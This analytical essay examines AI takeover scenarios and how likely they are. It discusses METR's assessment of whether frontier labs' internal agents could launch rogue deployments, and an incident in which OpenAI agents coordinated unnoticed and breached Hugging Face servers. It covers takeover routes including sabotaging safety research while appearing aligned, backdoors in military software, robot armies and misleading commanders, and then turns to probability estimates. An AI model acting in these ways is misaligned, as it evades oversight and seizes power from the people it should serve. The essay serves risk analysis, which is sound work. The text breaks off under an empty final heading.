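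The exercises are also poor independent support for *AI 2027*, because *AI 2027* drew on about 25 of them. They are more useful for finding moves that a writer has missed. If several groups of players started from the same position and all found a way to pause that the story leaves out, that would be a good reason to doubt the story.

### What companies and their reviewers report

Anthropic has published assessments of the risk that its models sabotage the people who use them. Its 2025 pilot report on Claude Opus 4 concluded that the risk of the model's misaligned actions contributing to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) lists a review of that pilot among its work. METR later reviewed part of Anthropic's 2026 risk report and agreed that the risk was low.

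An outside review makes it harder for a company to overlook unwelcome evidence. However, a conclusion about one model soon goes out of date when companies replace their models every few months. Some reviews are also tied to a public release, as when METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release in November 2025, but a takeover scenario can begin while a model is still in internal use.

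METR's *Frontier Risk Report* covers internal AI use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, along with non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR then asked whether the agents in use between 16 February and 16 March 2026 had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment.

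METR concluded that the AIs plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, which its *Progress Report* (2026) calls "minimal", but lacked the means to make it highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise late in the year.

This was a good warning. Within four months, hundreds of OpenAI's agents were working together without the company's knowledge. OpenAI had started all their runs, so the incident doesn't confirm that agents could set up a deployment of their own. But it happened at one of the four companies METR had examined, which suggests that a company may miss the first signs even after a fairly specific warning.

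The companies could not veto the public report, which METR considers a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could have left the project without readers knowing. Companies could also remove non-public information from the report, and METR pointed this out only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR avoided inviting comparisons between the companies and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions, and one reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company does.

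These arrangements are most likely to fail when they matter most. A company that found its best model was scheming would have a strong reason to withdraw from them quietly, and a reviewer that objected strongly might lose access to the next model. Mandatory reviews would remove the first problem and reduce the second.

### After the summer of 2026

The industry's response to the Hugging Face incident is the closest thing to a real test of the fourth step. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). So a leading company can stop for a while, even with rivals close behind. Altman later said on a podcast that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt.

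On 28 July, staff at the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, including those of chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The software developer Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324 signers, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, a handful of worried researchers argue against their own leaders. If the leaders of real companies already take the danger seriously, a committee might need less evidence to vote for a pause.

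The signers asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but the statement commits nobody to slowing down. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the tools would be used if a slowdown ever became necessary. Some signers wanted more. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that people had to coordinate a slowdown to survive. In its endorsement, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI places the need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

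Axios calls the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing whatever the others do, although all of them would be better off if they all slowed down, so promises to slow down are worthless without penalties. But a company that fears its own AI may prefer to slow down as long as the others do too. It then mainly needs a way to check that they have slowed, and tools for checking could be enough. The signatures are weak evidence for this more hopeful version, because a chief executive risks very little by signing.

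Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September, ranks human control above a model's capability and autonomy. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training and intends a revised version to guide development from 2027. The code makes the company's intentions clear, as OpenBrain's written rules did, but nobody at OpenBrain could check whether the model had adopted those rules.

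There is little sign that development slowed overall. Google published its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon in the autumn, and METR's estimate of doubled progress at Anthropic is for October, three months after the incident. This is some evidence that a serious warning would not bring a lasting pause.

The summer was an imperfect parallel to the committee's vote, though. The agents had broken into another company's servers, but they hadn't shown a lasting plan to take control, and OpenAI could reasonably think that better security would prevent a repeat. Many people noticed, most of those who spoke up agreed that the danger was real, and the companies carried on while asking for a way to stop together. That fits the third failure better than the other two, although the danger was still low enough that carrying on was easy to defend.

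## Checking the step from a company to a state

In the last step of a takeover scenario, an AI that already runs a company gains power over states. But a company has no army. Police could enter OpenBrain's datacentres and cut off the electricity, and soldiers could follow if the police met resistance. The scenario therefore has to explain how the AI turns control of computers into physical force, or why nobody uses force against the AI while they still can. Critics of takeover scenarios concentrate on this step.

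### Why an army might depend on one company

In Planned Obsolescence's *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra writes that people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Software developers already need it to find and patch flaws fast enough. Auditors may need it to catch AI-run fraud, and if drones can hunt down anyone anywhere, police may need drones of their own. She argues that every country's military would eventually depend wholly on AI to defend the country against other countries' AI-run militaries.

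If the AIs running the American and Chinese militaries were both badly misaligned, they might cooperate against both governments, as they do in *AI 2027*. Developers are likely to train them in broadly similar ways, so a fault in one could easily appear in the other.

Cotra thinks the situation would be precarious even without misalignment. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years, but a lead of a few months matters more when research speeds up. If AI made research 20 times as fast, a three-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old speed. Perhaps no other AI could then defend against the leader's, so governments would have to rely on the company for protection from its own AI. The company could sell them an AI secretly loyal to its chief executive. It could also keep its best models to itself and use them to develop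 weapons.

She is interested in two remedies. Companies would have to sell any model they use internally, and they would have to train models to obey the law rather than the company, with safeguards against anyone secretly training them otherwise. A third party would check that companies follow both rules. The first rule would protect better against an ambitious chief executive than against a misaligned AI, because selling such an AI would also put it into more governments and armies.

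Ryan Greenblatt, who investigated the Hugging Face incident with Cotra, described several routes to takeover in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. He finds the route in which "humans give the AIs everything they need" most plausible. In this scenario, the AIs sabotage safety research but otherwise behave well, industry booms, and people conclude that AI has turned out fine. The AIs act only if people get in their way, and by then AIs also run the armies.

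In Greenblatt's "sudden robot coup", the United States and China each build a vast robot army to compete with the other, and the robots then seize power. He thinks this wouldn't require very superhuman AI. A remote off switch for the robots is hard to make reliable, because it has to receive a signal from far away, and a clever AI must not be able to block the signal or tamper with the switch.

Greenblatt also mentioned biological attacks, new weapons invented by very superhuman AI, and manipulation so effective that people act wildly against their own interests. He wasn't sure such manipulation would ever be possible. He said a big source of disagreement is how much thinking power helps with a takeover, because an AI with excellent plans still needs missiles, factories or people to carry them out.

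### Steckler's case against

Jake Steckler, a former US military officer, thinks this is much harder than Cotra and Greenblatt suggest. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, accepts that agents escaping their test environments and hacking companies deserve serious concern. He doubts that these events lead to a rogue AI overthrowing governments by military force. Even if an AI wanted to, he argues, it would have to use some combination of three routes:

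1. It could take control of existing weapons, most likely drones and other systems that the military had already handed over to AI.
2. It could build its own weapons, in automated factories or by persuading enough people to make them.
3. It could convince armies not to fight back, by threatening or persuading their leaders, or by controlling something as dangerous as America's nuclear arsenal.

Steckler argues in most detail against the first route. The US military has over 2 million troops and roughly 750 bases abroad, in about 80 countries and territories. It has thousands of fighter aircraft and bombers, hundreds of warships, thousands of tanks and artillery pieces, and millions of small arms. People operate this equipment, and most of it is physically secured and has no internet connection. Steckler was once responsible for about $400 million worth of equipment, including attack helicopters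 and reconnaissance drones. He says AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid.

According to Steckler, today's "AI-enabled" drones don't change this much. Pilots fly most of them, and the AI on board is built for particular tasks rather than being a leading general-purpose model. People also have to launch the drones. Someone has to switch on a small drone before its pilot can fly it, and crews load larger attack drones onto catapults.

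For an AI to take over the military, the United States would therefore have to replace much of this equipment with technology that doesn't exist yet. Steckler expects that to be slow, because the military has struggled for decades to replace old technology even when something better was available. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made them obsolete. Until 2019, the system for commanding America's nuclear forces relied on a type of large floppy disk from the 1970s. The Air Force first fielded the A-10 attack aircraft in 1975 and recommended replacing it in 1986, but was still flying it decades later.

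Steckler accepts that an AI might overcome any one of these obstacles, but he argues that a takeover is improbable by default because so many unlikely events would have to happen together. Meanwhile, people would have years to become more alert to the danger. He also thinks takeover stories could be counterproductive, since policymakers and national security staff are likely to dismiss them. He argues that the same people would be easier to persuade about the risk of poorly controlled AI in today's military, and that many of the same safeguards would reduce both risks.

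### Taking over existing weapons

Steckler's description of today's weapons is hard to dispute. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz said that large language models aren't suited to powering autonomous weapons and that the Pentagon wasn't using them for that. An AI that took over Anthropic or OpenAI tomorrow would therefore not gain command of drones.

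It might still reach them indirectly, if armed forces used the company's models to write or check the drones' software. Tom Davidson, who studies AI-enabled coups, warns in The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* about hidden backdoors that someone could activate later. He is mainly concerned with people planting them. A misaligned AI that did the programming could also plant one, but someone would still have to launch the drones.

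Steckler's historical examples are less convincing, because they show how slowly the military gets rid of old equipment, and it can add drones without scrapping any tanks. Suppose robotic forces start with a twentieth of the strength of human-operated forces and double every year. They would overtake the human-operated forces in a little over four years, even if the military retired nothing. If doubling took three years, they would need about 13. The important questions are how fast robotic forces grow and whether they depend on an AI that people can't control.

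The Pentagon is trying to make them grow faster. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. The Pentagon plans to send the President its choice of commander by 7 January. Creating the command requires legislation, but the memo says Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't pass any.

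A year is fast for a new military command, so the plan is evidence that the Pentagon will automate faster than it gave up horses. But the deadline applies only to the headquarters, which may take many more years to change how the forces fight. The memo also calls for guidance on career fields in robotics, which suggests the planners expect people to keep working with these machines.

Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, expects the larger change to take decades. In an interview recorded in October 2025, which Rodriguez summarises, he described a possible "battlefield singularity", the point at which war moves too fast for human thought. Competition might then push armies to take people out of decisions. Scharre agrees with Cotra about this competitive pressure and with Steckler about the pace of change.

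An American timetable may not apply elsewhere. War Room (2024), the Army War College's online journal, argues that authoritarian governments have extra reasons to automate. Some have too few young people to recruit, and many fear their own soldiers will turn on them. Autonomous weapons would ease both problems. If China automated first, the United States might feel forced to follow faster than its bureaucracy would like, which is how robot armies come about in Greenblatt's scenario.

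International rules are unlikely to prevent this soon. Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons at UN talks in Geneva for more than a decade without producing a treaty.

### Building new ones

The second route avoids the military's slow purchasing but needs factories. In another interview that Rodriguez summarises, Kokotajlo agrees that once AI matches people at mental work, physical machines and infrastructure become the main limit on its influence. He expects a rapid transformation of the economy to overcome this. In *AI 2027*, factories planned by AI are making a million robots a month after about a year.

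Military robots today are at a much earlier stage. *Killer robots are on the horizon* (Duncan, 2026) describes a video from the start-up Foundation in which its Phantom robot "gingerly" loads a mortar. Foundation's founder imagines much more capable autonomous weapons.

Better AI could improve robots quickly, since much of what they lack is software. But factories also need machine tools, metals, electricity and permits, and an AI can't get most of these without people noticing. In *AI 2027*, this isn't a problem because both governments want and approve the factories. The second route is therefore most believable when people help, as in Greenblatt's favourite story, and would be much harder for a hidden AI trying to build an army by itself.

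### Getting armies to stand down

An AI might not need to control weapons if it could determine what the people who control them believe. Steckler's equipment is mostly offline, but the officers who order its use depend on intelligence reports, maps and messages that increasingly pass through AI.

People have been most careful about giving AI control over nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* cites an American law for the 2025 fiscal year that calls for keeping a human in nuclear decisions, and a 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that AI should never have the authority to launch. It adds that political leaders have too much confidence in their own judgement to hand over the most important decision of their lives.

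These safeguards cover the launch decision but not everything that leads up to it. Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that image recognition or language models used elsewhere in the military can amplify other inputs that shape nuclear decisions. People may also check such systems less carefully than they should. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes automation bias, in which people rely too much on a machine and hand it judgements they should make themselves.

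Biddle (2026) says in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that AI has already contributed to one dangerous crisis, and complains that the tech world is too busy with imaginary doomsdays to pay attention to a real one. Biddle's account supports Steckler's view that poorly controlled military AI is already a threat. But causing a war by accident is much easier than deliberately getting two armies to stand down. To do that, an AI would have to mislead many officers at once, and keep misleading them while some of them compared notes.

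Agent-5 has a better chance in *AI 2027* because officials and commanders already trust its advice. The most believable version of the third route therefore also needs either years of growing dependence on AI or a very rapid change in how governments work.

### Which army does each story need?

The published stories use these routes in different combinations, so Steckler's objections hit some much harder than others.

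| Story | How the AI gets past armies | The army it needs |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Governments hand over military work and approve robot factories | Far more automated than today's |
| Cotra's sequence | Armies come to depend on the company's AI, which can then seize power | Far more automated than today's |
| Greenblatt's "sudden robot coup" | Robot armies turn on the governments that built them | Mostly robots |
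| Clymer's U3 | War and biological weapons weaken humanity | Today's would do |
| Sable | An epidemic makes the world depend on AI | Today's would do |

Steckler's figures on bases and helicopters count most against the first three stories if those stories happen soon. An AI that had taken over a company by 2028 would probably face armies still run mostly by people, so it would have to wait or find another way to take control.

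Waiting is risky for the AI. Greenblatt told 80,000 Hours that a misaligned AI might act early mainly because another AI might take control first, people might organise, or the AI itself might be impatient. Developers might also replace it with a model that has different aims. Slow military automation could therefore help people even if it only delayed the danger, because it gives them longer to find a hidden AI and might push the AI to act before it can win. The delay would not help if the company's AI also controlled its own replacement, since it could then wait safely.

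Steckler's argument applies much less to the two stories that use disease, since even a secure helicopter needs a crew. But Greenblatt points out that an AI that killed most people might ruin itself, because nobody would be left to maintain its machines. It would first need robots or loyal human helpers to keep industry going. Today's robots couldn't do that, so these stories also depend on better robots or on survivors.

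Intelligence may also help less in war than either side expects. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, argues that strategic air power failed in the war on Iran even with AI's help. This shows that an army with better computers doesn't automatically achieve its aims, though one campaign with today's AI can't settle what a much more capable system could do.

Steckler is right that each unlikely step makes the whole story less likely, but the steps in these stories aren't independent. Fear of China, for instance, could lead the United States to automate its forces, approve robot factories and ignore warnings about its AI. The AI also wouldn't need every route to work. If it couldn't capture tanks, it might still build robots or mislead generals. Both points make a takeover more likely than it looks from a list of obstacles, but they don't mean it would happen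 quickly.

### Could a government move first?

States currently have much more power over AI companies than the companies have over them. When Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about military use of Anthropic's models in early 2026, the government threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk. *Questioning Power* compares two commentators on the dispute. One thought the government would destroy Anthropic or remove its leaders unless the company accepted a subservient position. The other, Ball, pointed out that officials had milder options, such as cancelling the contract.

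*Strong Artificial Intelligence*, from Marine Corps University Press, describes a scenario in which the Supreme Court allows the government to seize AI companies because of "existential weapon-like threats to civilization". This is some evidence against Steckler's expectation that defence professionals will dismiss such dangers.

A government's power over a company might not last. *Will there be an AI hegemon?* uses "escape velocity" for the point at which a company grows too fast for others to coordinate against it. According to the essay, a single dominant power is much less likely if the move to superintelligence takes ten years. Conquerors such as Napoleon often succeeded while they moved quickly, then failed once they slowed down and their enemies had time to form alliances.

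Seizing the company would also not help if the government kept the AI running. In *AI 2027*, officials have a large say in OpenBrain, but they use it to protect the project from interruption. To stop a misaligned AI, a government has to be willing to switch it off and manage without it. That gets harder as armies change to suit AI. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that armies that adopt AI will probably add institutional procedures to make it work, and that one result may be "unmanageable administrative complexity". Officers who could no longer follow the procedures themselves would find it hard to go back to working without AI.

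### Endings without an army

An AI might also gain lasting power through wealth. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* examines whether AI could let one country dominate the others through much faster economic growth, without conquering them. Forethought thinks this would most likely happen if the United States and its allies extended their export controls on AI chips and outgrew authoritarian countries. A single company is less likely to outgrow the world, but Forethought still calls this "strikingly plausible".

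A country would need extraordinary growth to dominate the world economy. If it started with a quarter of the world's output and grew by 30% a year while everyone else grew by 3%, it would take about 14 years to reach 90%. If its economy doubled every year instead, it would take about five. An AI that controlled the leading company in such a country could become very powerful, though the government could still tax, regulate or seize the company.

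Whether this counts as a takeover depends on the definition. In his Cold Takes post *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky defines defeat strictly, as AI being able to kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, and explicitly excludes subtle manipulation. By that definition, economic dependence isn't a defeat, and even *AI 2027* might not contain one until the killing starts in 2030.

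The broader definition, control that people can't take back, fits these scenarios better. Suppose AI runs a country's power stations, hospitals and tax system. If the government could replace it in two years at great expense, the country depends on the AI but people are still in control. But if switching the AI off would cause a famine before anyone could replace it, people may have lost control without any use of force. That loss of control would be the kind of takeover in these scenarios only if the AI used its position for its own aims. Otherwise it would be closer to gradual disempowerment.

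The dependence would also have to be one-sided. As long as people run the mines, power lines and chip factories that an AI needs, it can't let society collapse without risking its own survival, so a government can refuse to give in to a threat to do so. That threat becomes much more credible once robots can do the work. A bloodless takeover would therefore probably need robot workers, even though it could do without robot soldiers.

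## Putting a probability on the whole story

A scenario can have six believable steps and still be improbable, because all six have to happen. We can assign probabilities to the steps to see how strong Steckler's objection about compounding is, and how much shared causes and alternative routes weaken it.

### Why detail makes a story more convincing

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman called Linda to 142 students. She was 31, outspoken and very bright, and had cared deeply about discrimination as a philosophy student. They asked the students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of the students, 85% chose the second answer, which can't be right because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy,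 after the term for a statement that two things are both true. The students had apparently judged how well each description fitted Linda.

Professional forecasters made the same kind of mistake about world events. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would completely suspend relations that year. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension with an invasion. The extra condition should have lowered the figure, but it gave the forecasters a reason why relations might break down.

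People seem to overrate detailed stories largely because the details are causally linked. In another experiment, 58% of students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the man over 55 was a second, unrelated man, the share fell to 29%. Takeover stories are full of causal links. In *AI 2027*, the committee votes as it does because DeepCent is close behind, and that vote lets Agent-4 build Agent-5. Each link makes the ending easier to believe, but each also has to hold for the whole story to be true.

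People can learn to avoid the error. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made it in one version of the Linda question. *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment* (Charness, Karni and Levin, 2009) found that fewer people made it when they could earn a small reward. Readers of a takeover story can ask themselves whether they would rather bet on the ending happening by any route or only by the route in the story, given that the first bet wins whenever the second does.

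In *The Simulation Heuristic* (1981), Kahneman and Tversky describe a related habit of judging how probable an event is by how easily one can imagine it happening. They had noticed informally that a scenario's plausibility depends much more on its weakest step than on the number of steps. A story with six steps at 70% each may therefore feel about 70% likely, although the chance of all six is only 12% if they are independent. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that writing a scenario in great detail can make the writers overestimate its probability for this reason.

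But imagination can also make a takeover seem less likely than it is. Kahneman and Tversky offered two relevant hypotheses, without experiments to support them. The first is that people underestimate outcomes produced by slow, incremental change, which would include a gradual takeover. The second is that people overlook outcomes with many unlikely causes, such as the failure of a plan. If a plan has 20 weak points and each has an independent 5% chance of ruining it, the plan fails 64% of the time. An AI hiding from its company faces this risk, and so does a company whose safety plan fails if any part of it fails.

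### An invented example

The probability of a whole story is the product of its steps' conditional probabilities, meaning the chance of each step given that all the earlier ones have happened. For example, the third step's conditional probability is the chance that the AI gains a hidden foothold if the company has already handed over its research and the AI already has aims its makers didn't intend.

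The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic and are not estimates. The outer columns lower or raise each figure by 0.15.

| Step | Lower | Middle | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The company hands AI research to its AI | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 2. The AI has aims its makers did not intend | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 3. It gains a hidden foothold | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 4. People do not notice or do not stop it | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
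| 5. It shapes its successors and runs the company | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 6. States depend on it and lose power to it | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| All six | 0.3% | 2.4% | 10.8% |

None of the middle figures is below 0.4, yet the product is 2.4%. The product is also very sensitive to the figures chosen. Two careful readers could easily differ by 0.15 on a step like the second. If they differed by that much in the same direction on every step, one reader's answer would be more than four times the other's, so the decimal place in "2.4%" means very little.

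The estimate so far assumes that the last step can happen in only one way. Suppose the AI has three independent routes, such as taking over existing weapons, building new ones or persuading armies to stand down, each with a 0.4 chance of working. All three fail with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, so at least one works with probability 0.784. This raises the probability of the whole story from 2.4% to 4.7%.

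More routes would add little to the total, because the first five steps together have a probability of 6% and the total can't exceed that even if the last step is certain. Someone who thinks a takeover is much more likely has to give those five steps a higher probability or think a takeover could happen without them.

### When the steps share a cause

Take three steps that each have a 0.5 chance. If they are independent, all three happen 12.5% of the time. Now suppose that the company is equally likely to be careful or careless. At a careful company each step has a 0.1 chance, and at a careless one 0.9. Each step still has a 0.5 chance overall, but the chance of all three is very different:

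- At a careful company, all three happen 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).
- At a careless company, they happen 72.9% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).
- The average of the two is 36.5%, almost three times the independent figure.

Multiplying conditional probabilities gives the same result if the reader updates each one on the earlier steps instead of using 0.5 throughout. Once the first step has happened, the company is probably careless, so the chance of the second rises from 0.5 to 0.82. After two steps, the chance of the third is 0.89. The product of 0.5, 0.82 and 0.89 is again 36.5%.

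A shared cause has the opposite effect on alternative routes. If three independent routes each have a 50% chance of working, at least one works 87.5% of the time. With the same split between careful and careless, the figure falls to 63.5%, because whatever blocks one route tends to block the others.

Steps might also share causes other than carelessness, such as a race with China or the AI's own ability. An AI clever enough to hide from its company's monitors is also more likely to mislead generals. So it can be more useful to find out what sort of company and AI the story involves than to refine the average figure for each step. In the example above, learning that the company is careful would cut the probability from 36.5% to 0.1%.

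### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is the best-known attempt to do this with real estimates. He broke the argument into six premises about the world by 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise, in plain words | Carlsmith's probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands what power would do for it | 65% | 65% |
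| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Building versions that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building versions that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
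| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

His reasons for the middle premises are more useful than the total. He put the third at only 40%, partly because he thought pretending to be aligned was a fairly specific behaviour that would need an AI to care about being put to use and be able to avoid detection. He also expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems. On the fourth, he expected many warning shots before any very large failure, so the premise would hold only if people responded to them inadequately. On the fifth, he pointed out that $1 trillion of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far short of the end of human control.

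Carlsmith's argument covers more than gradual takeovers. The AI could belong to anyone, and it wouldn't have to hide inside the company that made it or take over that company, so his total can't simply be applied to the six steps. His first two premises also look much less uncertain in late 2026 than they did in 2021. A reader who treats both as certain and keeps his other four figures gets about 10%.

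He acknowledged that his estimate was unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was thinking about. The whole picture felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and such pictures are usually wrong. But a catastrophe could also happen by a path that doesn't fit all six premises, and he would add a percentage point or two for that. He also noted that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already concerned about it.

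### Is it a mistake to multiply?

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks this way of estimating is misleading. In what he calls the "multiple-stage fallacy", a writer splits an event into stages, gives each a moderate probability, multiplies them and concludes that the event is very unlikely.

Yudkowsky's main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to survive and gave him a 50% chance at each. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of surviving the remaining two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

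According to Yudkowsky, three things commonly go wrong:

- People don't update enough when they imagine the earlier stages succeeding. Silver probably pictured the Trump of August 2015 trying to win delegates the next spring, when he should have pictured a Trump who had already surprised everyone for months.
- They forget that an event can happen without some of the stages.
- They avoid very high probabilities, so each extra stage pulls the total down.

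The last problem is easy to reproduce. If readers give each of six stages a probability of 0.8, the whole story comes out at 26%. If a sceptic splits each stage into two and readers again give 0.8 to every one, the total falls to 7%, though nothing about the event has changed. Readers would have to give each of the 12 stages about 0.89 to keep the total at 26%. A worried writer can push the estimate the other way by listing six things that must all go right for people to stay in control. If readers give each of those 0.8, disaster seems 74% likely.

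Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) will work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional, though he hadn't explained this clearly enough, and that he had left out alternative routes because one seemed far more likely. Before anyone called the method a fallacy, he wanted to see more examples of people using it and whether it had helped them. A reader who had taken part in the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time.

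Another reader defended part of Yudkowsky's criticism. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that a person's freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, it would probably be for a reason that also improved most of the later odds, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry. As with the careful and careless companies, the later odds depend on how the earlier steps went, and it is very hard to adjust for this across about 30 separate probabilities.

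Silver's forecast is weak evidence against the method, since events with a 2% chance should happen one time in fifty and Yudkowsky chose a case where one was happening. The formula is correct, but Yudkowsky has shown that people can easily put bad numbers into it. His first complaint applies strongly to takeover stories. If an AI has run a hidden foothold for months, the company's monitors must be worse than people thought, so the chance that they will miss its next move should go up.

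Estimating the probability of the whole story directly isn't an obvious improvement, because that is how people fall for the conjunction fallacy. Carlsmith similarly warns that an argument with very few premises can hide how many things have to be true for its conclusion to hold. He tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He didn't think this proved much, since he was already used to his earlier figures. Readers can run the same check on their own estimates. If a reader's direct guess is 20% but the steps multiply to 2%, at least one of the two figures is wrong, and the reader can look for the step that accounts for the gap.

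### Counting many routes at once

*Attack graphs for AI takeover* (Morgan S, 2026) suggests using attack graphs, a tool from computer security, to cover many takeover stories at once. An attack graph is a diagram of the intermediate goals an attacker might reach, with arrows showing which goals make others possible. If an attack has five stages and three ways to complete each, a graph of 15 goals covers all 243 complete stories.

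The graph can also prevent double counting. Suppose two routes share a first goal with a 0.3 chance of success, and each then needs a different second goal with an independent 0.5 chance. Each route has a 15% chance of success. The chance of achieving at least one of the second goals is 0.75, but both routes fail if the shared goal fails, so the chance that at least one route works is 0.3 × 0.75, or 22.5%. Treating the routes as fully independent would overstate this as 28%.

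Morgan S separates what an AI can think of and plan from the physical means it starts with. An AI in charge of a large robot army would need much less skill to take over than one confined to computers under strict control. So nobody can tell whether a model is capable of a takeover by testing the model alone, because that also depends on what people have connected it to.

Morgan S puts no probabilities on the graph, and admits that the risk of detection on one route is hard to quantify. The graph starts with a small rogue deployment by a scheming AI, which Morgan S assumes the AI can expand inside the company. This skips two of the hardest questions, whether the AI would want control and whether it could get started. This kind of takeover can't be more likely than the initial rogue deployment, however many routes branch out from it.

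The graph has other weaknesses. It contains only the routes its author has thought of, and a very capable AI might find others, which would make the answer too low. The answer could also be too high, because a failed attempt on one route could alert people and lead them to close the rest, and a graph with fixed arrows doesn't show this. Readers can also be impressed by the size of a diagram with dozens of routes, even if every route depends on the same doubtful assumption.

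### What experts and forecasters say

Readers can compare their own estimates with survey results, but no recent survey includes a question about a gradual takeover that starts inside an AI company. The most widely used question, from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, is about the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline.

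Two studies reuse the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers of an audience at Harvard University. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the question to 241 AI models from 33 developers.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* instead covers the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. A panel of AI experts estimated this chance between 19 May and 10 June 2026. They gave one estimate for slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and another for rapid progress, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

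| Who answered | Event | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 5% |
| Audience at Harvard, before the event | Almost the same question | In the 40–60% range |
| 241 language models, November 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 10% |
| AI experts, mid-2026, if progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | 2% |
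| AI experts, mid-2026, if progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | 10% |

Answers varied widely around the medians. Among the AI researchers, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, and a minority of high answers pulled the mean up to 16.2%. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is.

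### Why the answers differ so widely

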